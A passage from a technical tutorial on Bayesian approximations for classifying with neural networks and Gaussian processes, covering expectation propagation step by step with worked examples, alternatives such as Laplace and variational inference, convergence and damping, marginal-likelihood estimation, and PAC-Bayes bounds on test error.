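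The optimiser's probability passes through 2/3 somewhere between 0.54 and 1, so a moderate amount of overtraining would improve the match. Mingard and colleagues found something like this in real networks. Training for 64 more epochs after the first epoch without errors reduced the scatter between optimiser and Bayesian probabilities, and the average test error with the Adam optimiser fell from 2.20% to 1.73%. They suggest that the extra epochs let the optimiser get closer to a steady state. The two-weight calculation doesn't predict how large the effect should be in a network with 1.85 million weights and ordinary step sizes, but it shows that the stopping argument is a heuristic. The step likelihood has the right set of functions, but whether it has the right probabilities within that set has to be tested by experiment.

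### What "CE loss" means in these papers

Mingard and colleagues "informally refer to this method as 'using the CE loss'". In a graph with that label, only the trained networks used cross-entropy, and the Bayesian probabilities come from the step likelihood. For the film-review experiments, the Bayesian probabilities come from the probit likelihood instead, because EP was numerically unstable with the step likelihood.

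### Turning labels into Gaussian targets

One can also keep the exact formulas for squared loss but choose the targets and noise more carefully, rather than using ±1 and a constant. *Likelihood approximations via Gaussian approximate inference* (Bui, 2024) compares several ways of doing this, including Laplace matching (Hobbhahn and Hennig, 2022).

The recipe for two classes treats each label as one toss of a coin with an unknown probability ω of landing on +.

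1. Give ω a Beta prior, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with a small pseudo-count ε for each side.
2. Update it on the observed label. A label of + gives Beta(1 + ε, ε).
3. Change variables to the latent scale, ψ = log(ω/(1 − ω)). The density of ψ is a skewed bell.
4. Replace the bell with a Gaussian. Its mean becomes the regression target and its variance becomes the noise for that training example.

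Laplace matching centres the Gaussian at the peak of the bell-shaped density and matches its curvature there, which for Beta(α, β) gives a mean of log(α/β) and a variance of (α + β)/(αβ). Moment matching uses the density's mean and variance. Variational matching minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gaussian to the density. For several classes, the same approach produces one Gaussian per class for every training example.

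The methods can give very different targets for the same label. With ε = 0.1, Laplace matching turns + into a target of 2.4 with noise variance 10.9, while moment matching gives a target of 10 with noise variance 103. In the three-input example, these give a positive test output with probability 0.58 and 0.54, compared with about 0.65 under the logistic likelihood. The probability also depends on the pseudo-count, since Laplace matching gives 0.52 with ε = 0.01 and 0.61 with ε = 0.5. Bui notes that smaller pseudo-counts bring the recipe closer to the original likelihood but make the bell harder to approximate, and tunes the pseudo-counts on the training data.

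In larger experiments the better variants do well. Bui trained an image network, ResNet-18, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset:

| Training loss | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 93.5% | 0.040 |
| Squared loss on raw labels | 91.2% | 0.690 |
| Laplace matching | 92.2% | 0.251 |
| Variational matching | 93.7% | 0.040 |

Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The choice of variant mattered even more for Gaussian-process classifiers. On a dataset with 11 classes, Laplace matching misclassified 9.1% of the test examples and variational matching misclassified 0.5%.

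As with plain squared loss, the marginal likelihood of the transformed model can't replace P(f) or P(S), and it can also mislead kernel choice. On the ionosphere dataset, Bui found that Laplace matching and moment matching on the latent scale produced marginal-likelihood surfaces very different from those of the exact likelihood, and favoured smoother functions.

The recipe also fixes the Gaussian for each label in advance, from the label alone. An image therefore gets the same target and noise whether the rest of the training set makes its label nearly certain or unlikely. Expectation propagation also replaces each likelihood factor with a Gaussian, but it chooses each Gaussian based on all the others.

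## Expectation propagation step by step

If every training label came with its own regression target and its own noise variance, the formulas for squared loss would give the posterior directly. Only the diagonal of K + σ²I would change. Expectation propagation (EP) computes such targets and variances for classification. It keeps the Gaussian prior and replaces the likelihood factor of each training point with a Gaussian function of that point's latent output, called a site:

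$$p(y_i\mid f_i) \;\approx\; Z_i\,\mathcal{N}(f_i;\,\mu_i,\,\sigma_i^2)$$

The site mean μ_i plays the part of the target and the site variance σ_i² that of the noise. The height Z_i is necessary because the likelihood is a probability distribution over labels and not over f_i. The step factor, for example, has infinite area under it. Once all the sites are known, the approximate posterior q of the training outputs is Gaussian, with

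$$\text{covariance } A = (K^{-1}+\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean } \mathbf{m} = A\,\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

where Σ is the diagonal matrix of site variances and **μ** the vector of site means. The test outputs then follow from the regression formulas, with Σ in place of σ²I and **μ** in place of **y**. The remaining problem is to find good sites.

### From one pass to repeated passes

An older method, assumed-density filtering, processes the training points one at a time. It starts from the prior, multiplies it by the exact factor of one point, replaces the result with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and moves on to the next point. The final approximation depends on the order of the points, and the method never revisits an early approximation that turns out to be poor in light of later data.

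*Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2001) gives a way around this. Dividing the Gaussian after a step by the Gaussian before it gives a Gaussian approximation of the factor added in that step, called a site. Sites have no natural order, so one can return to any site, remove it, and recompute it given all the others. Assumed-density filtering is the first pass of EP. According to Minka, four or five passes are typically enough.

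Opper and Winther had derived an algorithm equivalent to EP in 2000 using methods from statistical physics. Minka's experiments confirmed that the two converge to the same solution, though EP converged faster and needed no step size.

### One update in formulas

Multiplying two Gaussian densities of the same variable gives another Gaussian, up to a constant. The precisions (1/variance) add, and so do the products of precision and mean. Dividing the densities subtracts these quantities instead. Most of EP consists of this arithmetic. For one training point with label y, let μ_q and v_q be the mean and variance of its latent output under the current approximation q. The update has five steps.

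1. Divide q by the point's site. The result is the cavity distribution, with

$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{cav}}} = \frac{1}{v_q}-\frac{1}{v_{\text{site}}}, \qquad \frac{\mu_{\text{cav}}}{v_{\text{cav}}} = \frac{\mu_q}{v_q}-\frac{\mu_{\text{site}}}{v_{\text{site}}}$$

2. Multiply the cavity by the true likelihood factor. The result is the tilted distribution, which is not Gaussian.

3. Compute the total mass Ẑ, mean and variance of the tilted distribution. With τ = 0 for the step likelihood and τ = 1 for the probit,

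$$z = \frac{y\,\mu_{\text{cav}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{cav}}+\tau}}, \qquad \hat Z = \Phi(z), \qquad r = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

$$\mu_{\text{tilt}} = \mu_{\text{cav}} + \frac{y\,v_{\text{cav}}\,r}{\sqrt{v_{\text{cav}}+\tau}}, \qquad v_{\text{tilt}} = v_{\text{cav}} - \frac{v_{\text{cav}}^2\,r\,(z+r)}{v_{\text{cav}}+\tau}$$

4. Choose the new site so that cavity times site has exactly these three moments:

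$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{site}}} = \frac{1}{v_{\text{tilt}}}-\frac{1}{v_{\text{cav}}}, \qquad \frac{\mu_{\text{site}}}{v_{\text{site}}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{tilt}}}{v_{\text{tilt}}}-\frac{\mu_{\text{cav}}}{v_{\text{cav}}}$$

$$Z_{\text{site}} = \hat Z\,\sqrt{2\pi(v_{\text{cav}}+v_{\text{site}})}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{cav}}-\mu_{\text{site}})^2}{2(v_{\text{cav}}+v_{\text{site}})}\right)$$

5. Recompute the mean **m** and covariance A of the whole approximation with the new site, since a change at one training point shifts the outputs at all the points correlated with it.

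The algorithm repeats these steps for every training point until the sites stop changing. Step 3 needs only a one-dimensional integral, however many training points there are, because each factor depends on a single latent output. *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) gives the probit version of these formulas.

The cavity approximates the leave-one-out posterior, which is the posterior given every training point except this one. *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (2015) explains that if the update used the exact leave-one-out posterior instead, the only approximation would be the final projection onto a Gaussian. But computing that posterior is as hard as the original problem, so EP builds the cavity from the other sites.

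The same label therefore produces different sites in different surroundings. Under the step likelihood, with a cavity variance of 1 and the label +1:

| Cavity mean | Chance of the label under the cavity | Site mean | Site variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.49 | 7.8 |

A label that the other data already predict gets a site with a large variance and barely changes the approximation. A surprising label gets a site with a small variance, centered just above zero, which pulls the output to the correct side of zero.

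### Two training points

In the three-input example, the two training inputs have label +1, every latent output has variance 1, and every pair of outputs has correlation 1/2. At the start there are no sites, so q is the prior and the cavity of either training output is the standard normal. The step likelihood then gives z = 0, Ẑ = 1/2 and r = 0.798. The tilted distribution is the standard normal restricted to positive values, with mean 0.798 and variance 0.363. The new site has precision 1/0.363 − 1 = 1.752, so its variance is 0.571 and its mean is 0.571 × 0.798/0.363 = 1.253.

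A parallel update gives both points this site, by symmetry. In the next pass, the cavity of each output includes the other point's site, which is evidence that the output is positive. The cavity mean rises to 0.5 × 1.253/1.571 = 0.399, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.25/1.571 = 0.841. This gives z = 0.435 and Ẑ = 0.668, and the tilted distribution has mean 0.897 and variance 0.394. The site becomes weaker because the label is less surprising.

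| Parallel pass | Site mean | Site variance | Probability that the test label is + |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.253 | 0.571 | 0.7564 |
| 2 | 1.336 | 0.742 | 0.7506 |
| 3 | 1.339 | 0.739 | 0.7513 |
| 4 | 1.340 | 0.740 | 0.7512 |

After that, the numbers no longer change at this precision. The last column comes from the regression formulas. At the fixed point, the test output has mean 1.340/(1.5 + 0.740) = 0.598 and variance 1 − 0.5/2.240 = 0.777, so it is positive with probability Φ(0.678) = 0.751, compared with the exact value of 3/4. Integrating the prior times the sites gives EP's estimate of P(S), 0.3327, compared with the exact value of 1/3.

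A sequential pass updates q after every site. The first point visited gets mean 1.253 and variance 0.571, and the second gets mean 1.336 and variance 0.742. Assumed-density filtering would stop there, leaving different sites for two points that play identical roles. Further passes of EP remove the difference.

### What the updates optimise

The best Gaussian approximation to a posterior p, in the sense of minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

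$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(\mathbf{f})\,\ln\frac{p(\mathbf{f})}{q(\mathbf{f})}\,d\mathbf{f},$$

is the one with the same mean and covariance as p. Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, use a version of the divergence for functions that don't integrate to one. Its minimiser also has the right total mass, which for the prior restricted to an orthant is P(S). Unfortunately this is circular, since finding the minimiser requires the very quantities that we are trying to approximate.

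EP instead solves one small problem per training point, minimising the divergence from the tilted distribution to q while holding the other sites fixed. At a fixed point, each tilted distribution has the same mean and variance as the corresponding output under q. This doesn't make q the minimiser of the global divergence, as the example shows:

| Training outputs | Exact posterior | EP |
|---|---|---|
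| Mean | 0.8976 | 0.8969 |
| Variance | 0.401 | 0.397 |
| Covariance between the two | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The covariance is the least accurate entry. A product of separate sites, one per training point, can't in general reproduce the exact covariance matrix, because matching all the moments would require a site that couples the two outputs. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, note the same effect in a two-point example with a probit likelihood. They knew of no work that measured the error caused by the restriction to separate sites.

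In our example the restriction hardly affects the prediction. A Gaussian with the exact moments would assign probability 0.7510 to the test label +, compared with 0.7512 for EP, so most of the small error comes from treating a skewed distribution as Gaussian.

Minka showed that EP's fixed points are the stationary points of a global objective, an energy function minimised over some variables and maximised over others. The solution is therefore a saddle point, and an individual update may raise or lower the energy. For the same reason, EP's estimate of P(S) is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true value.

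### Laplace's method and variational inference

EP has two main alternatives that also produce a Gaussian approximation. Laplace's method finds the peak of the posterior, usually with Newton's method, and uses the Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature there. It takes less computation than EP, but it relies on the peak being representative of the whole distribution.

Kuss and Rasmussen show how Laplace's approximation can go wrong, using one latent output with a prior standard deviation of 5, a probit likelihood and the label +1. The posterior peaks at 1.85, but its long tail on the positive side raises its mean to 3.91. Laplace's Gaussian has mean 1.85 and standard deviation 2.34, so it puts 21% of its probability below zero, where the true posterior has 6%. For a single factor, EP produces a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the true posterior, which puts 10% below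 zero.

The mismatch gets worse in high dimensions, where nearly all the probability of a Gaussian lies in a thin shell far from its peak. Kuss and Rasmussen truncated a Gaussian with 767 weakly correlated coordinates (the correlation between any two was about 0.11) so that every coordinate was positive. The peak stayed at zero while the mean moved far from it, and samples of a single coordinate closely followed a bell curve. This supports EP, which assumes only that the distribution of each separate output is close to Gaussian.

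Laplace's method fails under the step likelihood. The likelihood is constant wherever it is positive, so inside the allowed orthant the posterior density is the prior density divided by P(S). This density increases towards the origin, which is the corner of every orthant, so the posterior peaks at **f** = 0 whatever the labels are. Laplace's method does not strictly apply there because the density jumps to zero at the boundary. If one uses the curvature just inside the orthant anyway, the method returns the prior unchanged, because the curvature there is the prior's. In the three-input example, it would give the test label a probability of 1/2 and set P(S) to 1.

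Variational inference minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q‖p), which is equivalent to maximising the right-hand side of

$$\ln P(S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(y_i\mid f_i)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{prior}\big)$$

This objective has two advantages over EP: it is a true lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and an optimiser can increase it until it stops improving. With the step likelihood, however, ln p(y|f) is −∞ wherever the sign is wrong, and every Gaussian assigns the wrong sign some probability. The bound is therefore −∞ for every q and cannot be optimised.

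The probit and logistic likelihoods avoid this because their logs are finite, but the approximation still tends to be too narrow, since the variational objective heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. Li, John and Solin (2022), in *Towards Improved Learning in Gaussian Processes*, note that the variational posterior has the same form as EP's, a Gaussian prior times one Gaussian site per training point. The sites differ because the variational ones come from the average of the log likelihood under q, whereas EP's come from the log of the average likelihood under the cavity, ln Φ(z). For a step likelihood, the log of the average is finite as long as the cavity gives the correct sign any probability.

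### Convergence and damping

Minka proved that EP has at least one fixed point if the likelihood factors are bounded, as the step and probit factors are. There may be several, and the iterations may diverge if they start too far from one. In Gaussian-process classification, however, Kuss and Rasmussen never saw EP fail to converge with the probit likelihood, and they conjecture that it always converges. Nickisch and Rasmussen report the same for the likelihoods they tried, but neither paper proves convergence.

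One reason for this good behaviour is that the factors are log-concave, meaning that their logarithms never curve upwards. Multiplying a Gaussian by such a factor can't increase its variance, so the tilted variance is never larger than the cavity variance, and the site variance is always positive. With factors that aren't log-concave, such as likelihoods that allow for outliers, a site variance can be negative, and the covariance matrix of q may no longer be valid.

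*Bounding errors of Expectation-Propagation* (2016) bounds how far EP's mean and variance can be from the true ones, but it requires the log of every factor to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The bounds therefore don't cover the step factor, whose log is flat wherever the factor is positive, or the probit factor, whose log has a curvature that approaches zero for large outputs.

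Parallel updates can fail even on simple data. Suppose a training set contains ten identical images, all labelled +1, and every output has prior variance 1. In the first pass, each site has variance 0.571, as before. In the second pass, the cavity of each output contains nine such sites, which make a positive sign practically certain. Each label then adds almost no information, and its site variance jumps to about 3,500. Sites with such large variances have almost no effect, so the third pass gives the same sites as the first, and the algorithm alternates between these two states forever.

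The usual remedy is damping, which moves each site only part of the way to its new value. The site's precision and its precision times mean each become (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the undamped update. With α = 1/2, the ten-image example stops oscillating and the sites settle over the following passes. Another remedy is to update the sites one at a time, so that each update takes account of the previous one.

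*Fast Convergent Algorithms for Expectation Propagation Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Seeger and Nickisch, 2010) describes another option, fractional EP, which removes and replaces only a fraction of each factor at a time. This can make the computation much more stable, but it changes the fixed point and hence the approximation.

Some versions of EP are guaranteed to converge. Opper and Winther's double-loop algorithm repeatedly solves an inner optimisation problem with the target means and variances fixed, then updates those targets in an outer loop. So and Turner (2024) show in *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* that ordinary EP is the same procedure with the inner loop stopped after one step, which makes it faster but loses the guarantee. Seeger and Nickisch made the guaranteed version practical by computing the variances, which take the most computation, only in the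 outer loop.

So and Turner focus mainly on models where the moments in step 3 have no formula and must be estimated from random samples. Converting these noisy moments into site parameters is nonlinear, so the noise biases the result and makes ordinary EP unstable. They propose updates that work with a single sample per step. The step and probit likelihoods don't have this problem because their moments are exact.

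### Numerical stability and computing time

Under the probit likelihood, a site's variance is never below 1. This follows from the formula for the tilted variance, because r(z + r) is always less than 1. The matrix K + Σ therefore has no eigenvalue below 1, and a computer can factorise it reliably even if two training images are nearly identical. The step likelihood has no such lower bound. In the earlier table, a surprising label had a site variance of 0.13, and a more surprising one would have a smaller variance. If several images are nearly identical and some of them have unexpected labels, K + Σ can come close to singular. This may be why EP was unstable with the step likelihood on the film reviews, where Mingard and colleagues had to switch to the probit.

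Very surprising labels also cause numerical problems in step 3. At z = −40, Φ(z) is about 10^−350, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so computing the ratio r means dividing by zero. Careful implementations compute ln Φ(z) directly and use r ≈ −z when z is very negative.

Kuss and Rasmussen describe several other precautions. They store each site as a precision and a precision times a mean, so that a missing site is simply a pair of zeros. They visit the sites in random order. And they never invert K, which may be close to singular, but rewrite the covariance as

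$$A = K - K\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,B^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}K, \qquad B = I+\Sigma^{-1/2}K\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

All eigenvalues of B are at least 1, so its Cholesky factorisation is stable.

Step 5 determines the computing time. Changing one site by δ in precision changes the whole covariance matrix, but only by a multiple of a single outer product:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A - \frac{\delta}{1+\delta\,v_q}\,\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}$$

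where **a** is the column of A that belongs to the training point. This takes about m² operations for m training points, so a sweep through all the sites takes about m³. For 10,000 images, that is 10¹² operations per sweep, roughly six times the factorisation that squared loss needs, and EP needs several sweeps. Rounding errors build up during the m small updates, so Kuss and Rasmussen recompute A from scratch after every sweep.

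Parallel updates replace these m small changes with one factorisation per pass. This takes a similar amount of arithmetic but runs much faster on modern processors, because they can work on large blocks of the matrix at once.

A bigger difference from squared loss is that EP must be rerun for each new labelling of the same images, because its site variances depend on the labels. In regression, the factorisation of K + σ²I depends only on the inputs, so it can be reused for any set of targets.

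### More than two classes

With C classes, each input has C latent outputs, one per class, usually with independent Gaussian-process priors. A likelihood factor now depends on all C outputs of its input, so its site is a C-dimensional Gaussian with a C-by-C covariance matrix, and the moments in step 3 are C-dimensional integrals. The softmax gives these integrals no closed form. The common alternative is the multinomial probit likelihood, which averages a product of normal probabilities over one auxiliary variable u:

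$$p(y=k\mid f_1,\dots,f_C) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\prod_{j\ne k}\Phi(u+f_k-f_j)\Big], \qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

This is the probability that output k is the largest after adding independent standard normal noise to every output.

The integrals are only part of the difficulty. The likelihood makes the outputs of different classes dependent in the posterior, and a direct implementation handles one covariance matrix for all mC latent outputs, which takes C³ times as long as the two-class case. Riihimäki, Jylänki and Vehtari (2012), in *Nested Expectation Propagation for Gaussian Process Classification with a Multinomial Probit*, review the ways in which researchers have dealt with this:

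- Seeger and Jordan (2004) kept the dependence between classes but restricted the site precision matrices to a special structure, so that the computing time grew only linearly with C. They computed the moments by C-dimensional numerical integration, which becomes slow as C increases.
- Seeger and colleagues (2006) and Girolami and Zhong (2007) treated the classes as independent in the posterior. This also gives linear growth and reduces the integrals to one or two dimensions, but it underestimates the uncertainty of the latent outputs.
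- Kim and Ghahramani (2006) used the multi-class step likelihood and treated each of its C − 1 inequalities per training point as a separate factor. Each factor compares only two outputs, so the two-class formulas apply. Their version takes (C − 1)³ times as long as a two-class problem, which is a factor of 729 for ten classes.

Riihimäki and colleagues use EP a second time, inside step 3. The tilted distribution of one training point, with u included as an extra variable, is a Gaussian in C + 1 dimensions times C − 1 probit factors. That is the posterior of a small two-class linear classifier, for which EP has closed-form updates. The inner run for each training point can continue from its sites in the previous outer pass. Its result also has the structure that makes the outer computation grow linearly with C. The method therefore keeps the dependence between classes without numerical integration,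 and its computation is about (C + 1)m³, or 11m³ for ten classes.

Riihimäki and colleagues also found that treating the classes as independent can slow convergence when the likelihood couples them strongly. The multi-class step likelihood needs extra caution because its allowed region is a polyhedron bounded by comparisons between outputs rather than an orthant, and Cunningham and colleagues found that EP can badly misestimate the probability of such a region.

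### Function values or weights

So far we have applied EP to the latent outputs at the training inputs, but it can also be applied to a model's weights. Minka did this for a linear classifier that predicts the sign of **w**·**x**, with a Gaussian prior on **w** and a likelihood that approaches a step function. Each likelihood factor depends on **w** only through **w**·**x**, so its site is a Gaussian function of **w**·**x**, and the same one-dimensional formulas give the moments. A pass takes about nd² operations for n training points and d weights.

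Such a classifier, like the two-weight network, is already a Gaussian process, so the two approaches give the same answer. For the two-weight network, EP could use either a 2-by-2 covariance matrix of the weights or an m-by-m covariance matrix of the outputs. Working with outputs allows any valid kernel, including those of infinitely wide networks, which have no finite list of weights.

The equivalence no longer holds when the network has a hidden layer whose weights are also uncertain. The latent output is then not linear in all the weights jointly, and the likelihood factor of each training point involves every weight in the network. *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors* (Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari, 2013) presents an EP algorithm for regression with one such hidden layer. To keep the algorithm tractable, the approximate posterior treats the incoming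 weights of each hidden unit as one group and the output weights as another, with all groups independent. The computing time then grows linearly with the number of hidden units and with the number of training points.

The hidden units in their network apply an odd function, so flipping the signs of a unit's output weight and all its incoming weights leaves the network's function unchanged. The posterior over the weights therefore has mirror-image peaks, and a Gaussian can't represent both. If the output weight comes too close to zero during the iterations, the estimates may jump between small positive and negative values and never converge. Jylänki and colleagues prevented this by allowing only positive output weights. The problem doesn't arise with a posterior over function values, because both versions of the weights give the same function values.

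The independence assumption may also become a problem in wide networks because, as in mean-field variational inference, it ignores the dependence between a unit's incoming and output weights. The theorem about variational inference doesn't directly apply to EP, though. EP on function values makes no assumption about how the weights depend on each other, because it has already integrated them out, exactly in the infinite-width limit.

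## Estimating the marginal likelihood and the probability of one function

EP yields a Gaussian posterior and an estimate of the marginal likelihood P(S). For classification, Mingard and colleagues obtained nearly all their Bayesian probabilities from such estimates and seldom sampled the posterior itself.

### The evidence formula

EP's estimate of P(S) is the integral of the prior times the sites, Z_i N(f_i; μ_i, σ_i²). The heights Z_i are constants and move outside the integral, which leaves a product of Gaussians. Its integral is the density that regression would give to the site means if they were noisy targets:

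$$P(S) \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol\mu;\,0,\,K+\Sigma)\,\prod_{i} Z_i$$

Let c_i and v_i be the cavity mean and variance of training point i. Inserting the heights from the EP update and taking logs gives

$$\ln P(S) \approx \sum_i \ln\Phi(z_i) + \sum_i\left[\tfrac12\ln(v_i+\sigma_i^2)+\frac{(c_i-\mu_i)^2}{2(v_i+\sigma_i^2)}\right] - \tfrac12\ln\det(K+\Sigma) - \tfrac12\boldsymbol\mu^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\boldsymbol\mu$$

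The first sum adds the log probability of each label given all the others. On its own it overestimates P(S) when the labels support one another, because it counts that support more than once. In the example with two training inputs, each label has probability 0.661 given the other, so the product is 0.437, but the true P(S) is 1/3. The remaining terms correct for this, and they cancel exactly when the outputs are uncorrelated under the prior. In the example, the two log heights sum to 2.0497 and the log density of the site means is −3.1501. The total is −1.1004, close to the exact value ln(1/3) = −1.0986.

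This estimate of ln P(S) is minus the energy that is stationary at EP's fixed points, so a small error in the sites changes the estimate only to second order. After one parallel pass in the example, the site variance is still 23% below its final value, but the formula gives P(S) = 0.3325, compared with 0.3327 at the fixed point.

### The ratio of likelihoods

Under the step likelihood, a labelling f that fits the training set has posterior probability P(f)/P(S). A labelling of 10,000 training images and 100 test images is just a longer list of labels, so the same formula gives both terms:

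1. Compute the kernel for all 10,100 inputs.
2. Run EP on the training inputs and record ln P(S).
3. Add the test inputs, with the labels that f gives them, run EP again and record ln P(f).
4. Subtract the two logs and exponentiate.

Steps 1 and 2 happen only once. Each further labelling requires another EP run on all the inputs, though it can start from the sites of the training run.

In the three-input example, with two training labels of +1, EP estimates P(+,+,+) as 0.2491 and P(+,+,−) as 0.0834, where the exact values are 1/4 and 1/12. The alternative to the ratio is to use EP's Gaussian posterior for the test output directly:

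| Test label | Exact | EP's Gaussian posterior | Ratio of likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.7500 | 0.7512 | 0.7486 |
| − | 0.2500 | 0.2488 | 0.2505 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.9991 |

The ratios don't quite add up to 1, because each comes from a separate EP run with its own error.

With many test images, the Gaussian posterior can be used by drawing samples and counting how often each labelling occurs, as with squared loss. One EP run is then enough for all labellings, and the frequencies add up to 1. But the test labels don't affect the sites, whereas the ratio method includes them as data and refits every site. Mingard and colleagues compared the two methods on labellings that occurred among a million trained networks, and found little difference for those with high probability. Both methods start from EP, so this comparison can't reveal an error they share.

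### Labellings with any number of errors

The main reason to use the ratio is that it can handle labellings of any rarity. To see how the posterior probability depends on test error, Mingard and colleagues created labellings with k errors, for values of k between 0 and 100, by flipping the true labels of k randomly chosen test images. They computed the ratio for 20 such labellings at each value of k. The average log probability fell almost in a straight line as k increased, and the probabilities spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. A straight line is roughly what we would expect if errors on different images are nearly independent, as their squared-loss samples suggested.

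More than half of the 2^100 labellings of the test set have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 has three or fewer. The total probability of making k errors is the average probability of a labelling with k errors multiplied by the number of such labellings. The posterior assigned individual accurate labellings high enough probabilities to outweigh the far greater number of inaccurate ones.

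The totals should add up to 1 over all values of k, but they came to about 0.1. Part of the shortfall may come from the small number of labellings sampled at each k. Because a few hard images cause most of the errors, a handful of labellings have most of the probability. There are 100 labellings with exactly one error, and a random selection of 20 misses any particular one 80% of the time. Mingard and colleagues also name the EP approximation as a source of error. They used direct sampling to check that they had missed no labelling of high probability.

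### A small difference between large logarithms

If P(S) is 10^−800, as in the earlier estimate for 10,000 MNIST images, ln P(S) is about −1,800. For a labelling with posterior probability 10%, ln P(f) is only 2.3 lower. To estimate that posterior probability to within a factor of 2, the difference between the logarithms must be accurate to 0.7, which is 0.04% of either one.

The risk comes from errors in the approximation. Rounding is rarely a problem, since double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits. On sets of 1,000 images, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that EP and Laplace's method gave log marginal likelihoods within about 10% of each other. For a log marginal likelihood of magnitude 1,800, a 10% error is 180, and an error of that size in one term changes the ratio by a factor of 10^78.

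The method works only because most of the error occurs in both terms and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If EP made the same error e in the log probability of every label, the error would be 10,000e in ln P(S) and 10,100e in ln P(f), so the subtraction would remove 99% of it. Real errors are less uniform. In the three-input example, the errors in the logs are −0.0018 for P(S), −0.0037 for P(+,+,+) and +0.0002 for P(+,+,−). Subtraction halves the error for the test label + but increases it for the test label −, because there the two errors have opposite signs.

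Adding test labels changes the sites of the training points, and unexpected labels change them most. The cancellation is therefore probably least reliable for labellings with many errors. The cancellation also requires the same kernel, likelihood and stopping rule in both runs. If the kernel is estimated from random networks, both runs must use the same networks, because two independent estimates would have unrelated errors.

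An error in P(S) alone does less harm than an error in P(f), because P(S) is the denominator of every labelling's posterior probability. The error multiplies all these probabilities by the same constant, so their ranking and relative sizes don't change. Mingard and colleagues usually rescaled their EP probabilities by a constant for this reason, but rescaling can't correct errors that differ between labellings.

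### A bound on test error

P(S) is also useful without P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues used it to bound the test error through PAC-Bayes theory, which proves guarantees that hold for most random training sets, whatever distribution the data come from ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They assume that the network can fit any training set drawn from the data without errors, which makes the problem "realisable", and that the learner draws its function from the posterior under the step likelihood. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets of m examples,

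$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

where ε is the average test error of functions drawn from the posterior.

This is a special case of a theorem that Langford and Seeger published in 2001. The general theorem covers any distribution Q from which the learner draws functions, and uses KL(Q‖P), the divergence of Q from the prior, in place of ln(1/P(S)). For the functions that fit the data, the posterior is the prior divided by P(S), so the log ratio of posterior to prior is ln(1/P(S)) for every such function. The divergence is therefore also ln(1/P(S)).

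A bound on the average allows a few draws to be much worse. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a version for a single draw h, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and at least 1 − γ over draws from the posterior:

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon(h)) \;<\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln m+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{m-1}$$

The proof bounds the prior probability of functions that fit the training data by luck despite having a test error of at least ε. Each such function gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the total prior probability of those that fit, averaged over training sets, is also at most (1 − ε)^m. A nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so this total is at most (1 − ε)^m/δ for all but a fraction δ of training sets. All the functions that fit have total prior probability P(S), so those with error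 at least ε make up at most (1 − ε)^m/(δP(S)) of the posterior. Setting this bound equal to γ and solving for ε almost gives the theorem.

The first step requires an ε fixed in advance, but the resulting ε depends on P(S), and hence on the training set. Valle-Pérez and Louis resolve this with a lemma by David McAllester, which adds the term ln m and changes the denominator from m to m − 1.

The bound depends so weakly on γ that the learner need not sample the posterior accurately. Suppose SGD finds some functions up to 10^10 times as often as the posterior does. With γ = 10^−12, SGD would still have at most a 1% chance of landing on one of the exceptions, and the numerator would grow by 28. With 10,000 examples, this would raise the bound on the test error by less than 0.003. Valle-Pérez and Louis also argue, without giving numbers, that SGD may not have to follow Bayesian inference closely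 for the bound to be useful.

### The numbers at 10,000 examples

Without the small logarithmic terms, the bound is ε ≤ 1 − P(S)^(1/m). P(S) is the product of the probabilities the posterior assigns to each training label given the ones before it, so P(S)^(1/m) is their geometric mean. If a model predicts no better than coin flips, this mean is 1/2 and the bound is 50%.

Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the bound for 10,000 training images from each of three datasets, grouping the first five classes against the last five. They used a convolutional network with four layers and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. The last column works backwards from each bound to the value of ln(1/P(S)) that it implies:

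| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound | Implied ln(1/P(S)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | 1,400 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | 1,800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | 1,900 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | 2,100 |
| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | 6,600 |
| CIFAR10 | Fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | 7,300 |

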